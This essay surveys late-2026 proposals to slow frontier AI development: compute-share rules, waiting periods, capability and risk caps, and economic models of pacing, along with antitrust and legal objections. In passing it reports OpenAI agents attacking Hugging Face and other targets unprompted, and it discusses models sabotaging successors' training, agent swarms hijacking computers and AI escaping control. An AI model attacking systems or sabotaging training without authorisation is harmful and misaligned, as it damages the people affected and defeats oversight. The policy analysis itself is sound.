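In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and their companies endorsed the letter within hours. Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some training afterwards, and some people in the industry thought the letter was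 the reason.

Amodei's September essay went further and called for a slowdown, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could hijack computers across the entire internet. His plan starts with evaluators embedded at each frontier company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

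In November he turned this into five principles for legislation. Three of them cover risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. Parekh explains that the other two would slow AI directly, one by requiring a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one, and the other by setting thresholds that block training when safety has not kept up. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable".

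### What a speed limit could restrict

A government could limit the computing power used to develop better models, the use of AI to build them, or how capable they become. The most detailed proposals are in *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project wrote in about a week in August 2026.

Its simplest proposal, meant as a stopgap, is to make companies use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none for training. For the longer term, it suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. This would let companies keep most of their revenue and, unlike a freeze on the largest training runs, would also restrict the experiments that make training more efficient.

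Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research because most projects involve both. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code from research done with the share of compute reserved for safety. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. This is a clever way to avoid judging every experiment, but companies might keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. The group suggests starting the share at 5% and raising it once the rules work.

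A company could also get around the limit by selling computing to an outside firm, counting this as serving customers, and buying back training data that the firm had made with it. The proposal would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data, and inspectors inside the company would check that it complied.

Waiting periods would let companies use only older models for AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei proposes the same kind of rule with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. The rule is aimed at "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei does not object to routine uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data.

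A long wait before each new model can be used for AI research would give the public access to the model before it helped build its successor. It would also delay any chance for the model to sabotage that successor's training. The wait would slow progress most when AI is speeding up research most, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will amount to much should expect it to cause little delay. Fixed shares of compute would cause most of their delay earlier, when models are less dangerous. The main difficulty with a waiting period is deciding which uses count as AI research. If safety work is exempt, companies will be tempted to label more of their work as safety.

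OpenAI's leaders prefer to limit capability itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable.

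Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He notes that OpenAI suggests "perplexity" as a standard for measuring progress. In its usual sense, perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Measuring it takes little compute, but language models have been better than people at predicting text for years, so it is an odd basis for a limit relative to people. It also gives little direct information about whether a model can design a pathogen.

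Downes is right that a limit without a number restricts nobody. But Altman's idea, a cap on capability, would keep AI below a chosen level for as long as the cap lasted, however cheap training became, whereas compute shares and waiting periods only delay a given capability.

If governments could run it well, the AI Futures Project would prefer a rule that caps risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, for example, 1% a month. The group gets that figure by imagining an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating all coding to beating top experts at nearly everything. It guesses that the chance of an AI takeover would be 75% at full speed, and that good regulation could cut this to 40%. Spread over three companies and 18 months, 40% is a little under 1% per company per month.

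The group admits this is an enormous risk to permit. American aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The approach is attractive because companies would have to slow down only when they were dangerous, and they would gain by choosing safer but less efficient designs. But nobody can measure such a risk the way inspectors can count chips. Companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and a hostile government could press for higher ones.

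The group's members also disagree about when to start slowing AI development. All of them would slow it sharply once AI can automate software engineering. Their median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. Some would slow it sharply today, while others think starting now would help only a little, if at all. They agree on starting with trials, such as requiring that 5–20% of compute go to safety research.

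### How much Anthropic has slowed down

Anthropic has begun with a much shorter wait than the one Amodei wants the law to require. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. It can use the model for safety and security research immediately. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company calls the wait an experiment.

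Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 122 days, or about three a year, and waits 14 days before using each one for research. Research would continue with the previous model during the wait. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one did, each day of waiting delays research by only a third of a day. If research stopped completely during the wait, the 14 days would lengthen the cycle by 14/122, or 11%.

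| Wait | Longer cycle if research stops | Longer cycle if the old model carries on | Time gained over six generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 11% | 4% | 28 to 84 days |
| 60 days | 49% | 16% | 4 to 12 months |
| 90 days | 74% | 25% | 6 to 18 months |

If each generation brings the same gain in capability, an 11% longer cycle would increase METR's doubling time from 3.6 months to 4.0, and a 74% longer cycle would increase it to 6.3.

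Häggström assumes that AI is six generations away from escaping human control, and calculates that the 14-day wait would delay this by at most 84 days. On the same assumption, the wait Amodei wants in law would delay it by 12 to 18 months if research stopped, which is about the year or two he hopes for. If the old model kept doing research, the delay would be only four to six months. So even a wait required by law would probably miss Amodei's target unless the agency lengthened it.

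Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. If the finished model is also six weeks late, the length of tasks it can manage will be about 23% shorter at any given date than it would have been. A single delay does not change the doubling time.

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway. Outsiders can't tell, although an embedded evaluator could. Anthropic's other steps look like bigger sacrifices. Parekh reports that Anthropic is moving over 100 technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment and security, after dozens had already moved. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse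 improve.

### What the extra time has to produce

Economists have built models of how fast a society should develop a dangerous technology. They disagree mainly because they assume different things about what happens while people wait.

In *The AI Dilemma*, published in 2024, Charles Jones assumes that waiting achieves nothing. AI makes consumption grow at a rate g each year but carries a yearly chance δ of ending humanity, and society decides how long to keep using it. The best time to stop is when

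v(c) = g / δ

The ratio v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, and is about 6 in the United States. It rises as people get richer, because another holiday adds less to an already comfortable life, while dying still means losing that whole life. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, society should stop developing it when v(c) reaches 10.

In Jones's model, how long society should run AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income falls as people get richer. If doubling anyone's income always adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should run AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If the benefit falls somewhat faster, society should stop after four and a half years, with incomes 57% higher and a 4% risk of extinction. Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also makes their lives much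 longer. Slowing AI down doesn't help in this model, because it reduces growth while the yearly danger stays the same, so the only useful limit is to stop.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also from 2024, that people learn about the danger as time passes. A new technology may or may not lead to a disaster, and some of its uses would be hard to reverse afterwards. If p₀ is the initial probability that it is dangerous, and a dangerous technology causes disaster at a yearly rate λ, the probability after t quiet years is

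p(t) = p₀e^(−λt) / (1 − p₀ + p₀e^(−λt))

If a technology has a 50% initial probability of being dangerous, and a dangerous technology would cause disasters at a rate of 20% a year, five years without a disaster lower that probability to 27%, and ten lower it to 12%. Society should therefore adopt the technology gradually and speed up as danger comes to seem less likely. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

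This result is less reassuring for AI. Five quiet years with weak models give little information about a much stronger one. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for this by distinguishing what people learn as time passes from what they learn by scaling a technology up. Scaling up is irreversible in their model, and a single company chooses how far to go. It gains disproportionately if the technology turns out well, or bears too little of the harm if it doesn't. The regulator chooses a maximum level ℓ for each period t to make this as large as possible:

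expected sum of β^(t−1) × V(μ, ℓ)

V is the benefit to society, μ is the current belief that the technology is good, and β is less than 1, so later benefits count for less. The regulator raises the maximum level as good news arrives.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or exactly what it wants. The company can do as it likes below the limit, without taxes or penalties. The proof works because the company is always at least as willing to take risks as society is. If it goes slower than the limit, it probably has bad news, and society gains from its caution. The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

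That is a strong argument for a cap over a tax, but Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be and who should set it. Their model also doesn't include a foreign rival. They think the 2023 pause letter was premature, because by the time they wrote their paper, AI had caused no significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal.

In an extension of the model, waiting also gives people time to make a bad technology safe. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes this the central question. In the model the danger of catastrophe at any moment, expressed as a monthly rate, is

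(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Suppose that operating the current AI model carries some danger each month, that each unit of added capability carries a further danger, and that safety knowledge reduces both. Slower progress means spending more months with dangerous models, while the total danger from adding capability stays the same. So a slowdown makes catastrophe more likely if people learn nothing about safety during it.

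How a company uses its compute during a pause therefore matters a great deal. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. From Gan's figures one can work out what a 12-month pause achieves:

| Use of compute during the pause | Cut in later danger | Cut if safety research is half as productive |
|---|---|---|
| All for customers | 40% | 23% |
| Usual share for safety | 64% | 40% |
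| Capability research switched to safety | 89% | 67% |
| All for safety | 94% | 76% |

The AI Futures Project's simplest pause, in which a company uses all its compute to serve customers, is the least useful of these pauses. The company still learns something, because it can study the models its customers use.

Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both a limit on danger and a limit on delay. The time needed for safety research is at least

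ln(final danger / permitted danger) / fastest monthly growth in S

Without new safety knowledge, the danger of operating the final model would be 57 times the permitted level, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If every chip were used for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction about 17 months. That fits within the 30 months available, which include 18 months of development at full speed and a 12-month delay before a rival catches up. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

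If safety research is 69% as productive as assumed, one policy that works is to put all compute into safety for a year and then develop AI at the original pace. The available compute quadruples during that year, so development then needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. But customers would get nothing for two and a half years, which few companies would accept. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the pause can be shortened to seven and a half months, and customers would lose about 4% of the value they would have received over five years.

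Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project and chose the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would cut it to 40%, as the group had guessed, so these numbers are not independent evidence that a pause works. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The model does show that the case for pacing depends on that unknown number, which makes Amodei's question of what to do with the time harder to avoid.

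### Objections and replies

Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He wants AI companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's best standards "woefully inadequate", and argues that by competing to lead the industry on safety, the company encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

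A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives the usual reply that stopping alone is a bad bet if AI has an 80% chance of going well in Anthropic's hands and a 60% chance in anyone else's. This assumes that Anthropic will get there first if it continues. If it has only an even chance of getting there first, continuing gives AI a 70% chance of going well. Suppose stopping might persuade the others to join a slowdown that raised that chance to 95%. Stopping would then be the better bet if it had more than a 29% chance of persuading them. Although these numbers are invented, the argument depends as much on how rivals would react as on how careful Anthropic is.

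Slowing AI development also delays cures that could save lives. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths, delaying it by six weeks would lead to about 700,000 more deaths, though the delay would outweigh that harm if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000. Companies can keep using existing models to work on medicine during a slowdown, and the AI Futures Project's plan would leave at least 70% of compute for customers' work.

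Another problem is that progress can be faster after a pause, because companies may keep buying chips while they wait. The AI Futures Project compares this unused compute to "dry tinder". Under Gan's assumptions, compute quadruples in a year, which doubles the speed of research. A company that paused for 12 months and then returned to full speed would therefore complete the next 18 months of progress in about 11. The pause would delay the final result by only about five months, and the most dangerous period would go by faster.

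This is a good argument against a pause with a fixed end date and no limit afterwards. Gan's policy avoids the problem by restricting how much compute goes to capability research once development resumes. A waiting period also helps, because it applies to every new model. For an international agreement, which could last much longer, the AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", so that a country abandoning the agreement could not use the chips it had accumulated.

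Companies that agreed to slow down together could also break antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. AI companies would have a better motive, but that might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding was necessary for public safety.

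Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A company can adopt a waiting period on its own, and a law that requires one would avoid most of the legal problem. The president can also approve voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, which gives the companies involved a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the coronavirus pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Legal permission would not make rivals agree, though, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get them to do so.

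It is less clear that the government could impose a speed limit under existing law. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could do so with almost no preparation, but accepts that some of its own proposals may need Congress to act. A commenter on its post replies that no statute mentions limits on training runs or on how companies divide their compute. The Supreme Court has also ruled that the president's emergency economic powers do not cover peacetime tariffs, which suggests it would be sceptical of using those powers to slow a technology. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would probably need an act of Congress.
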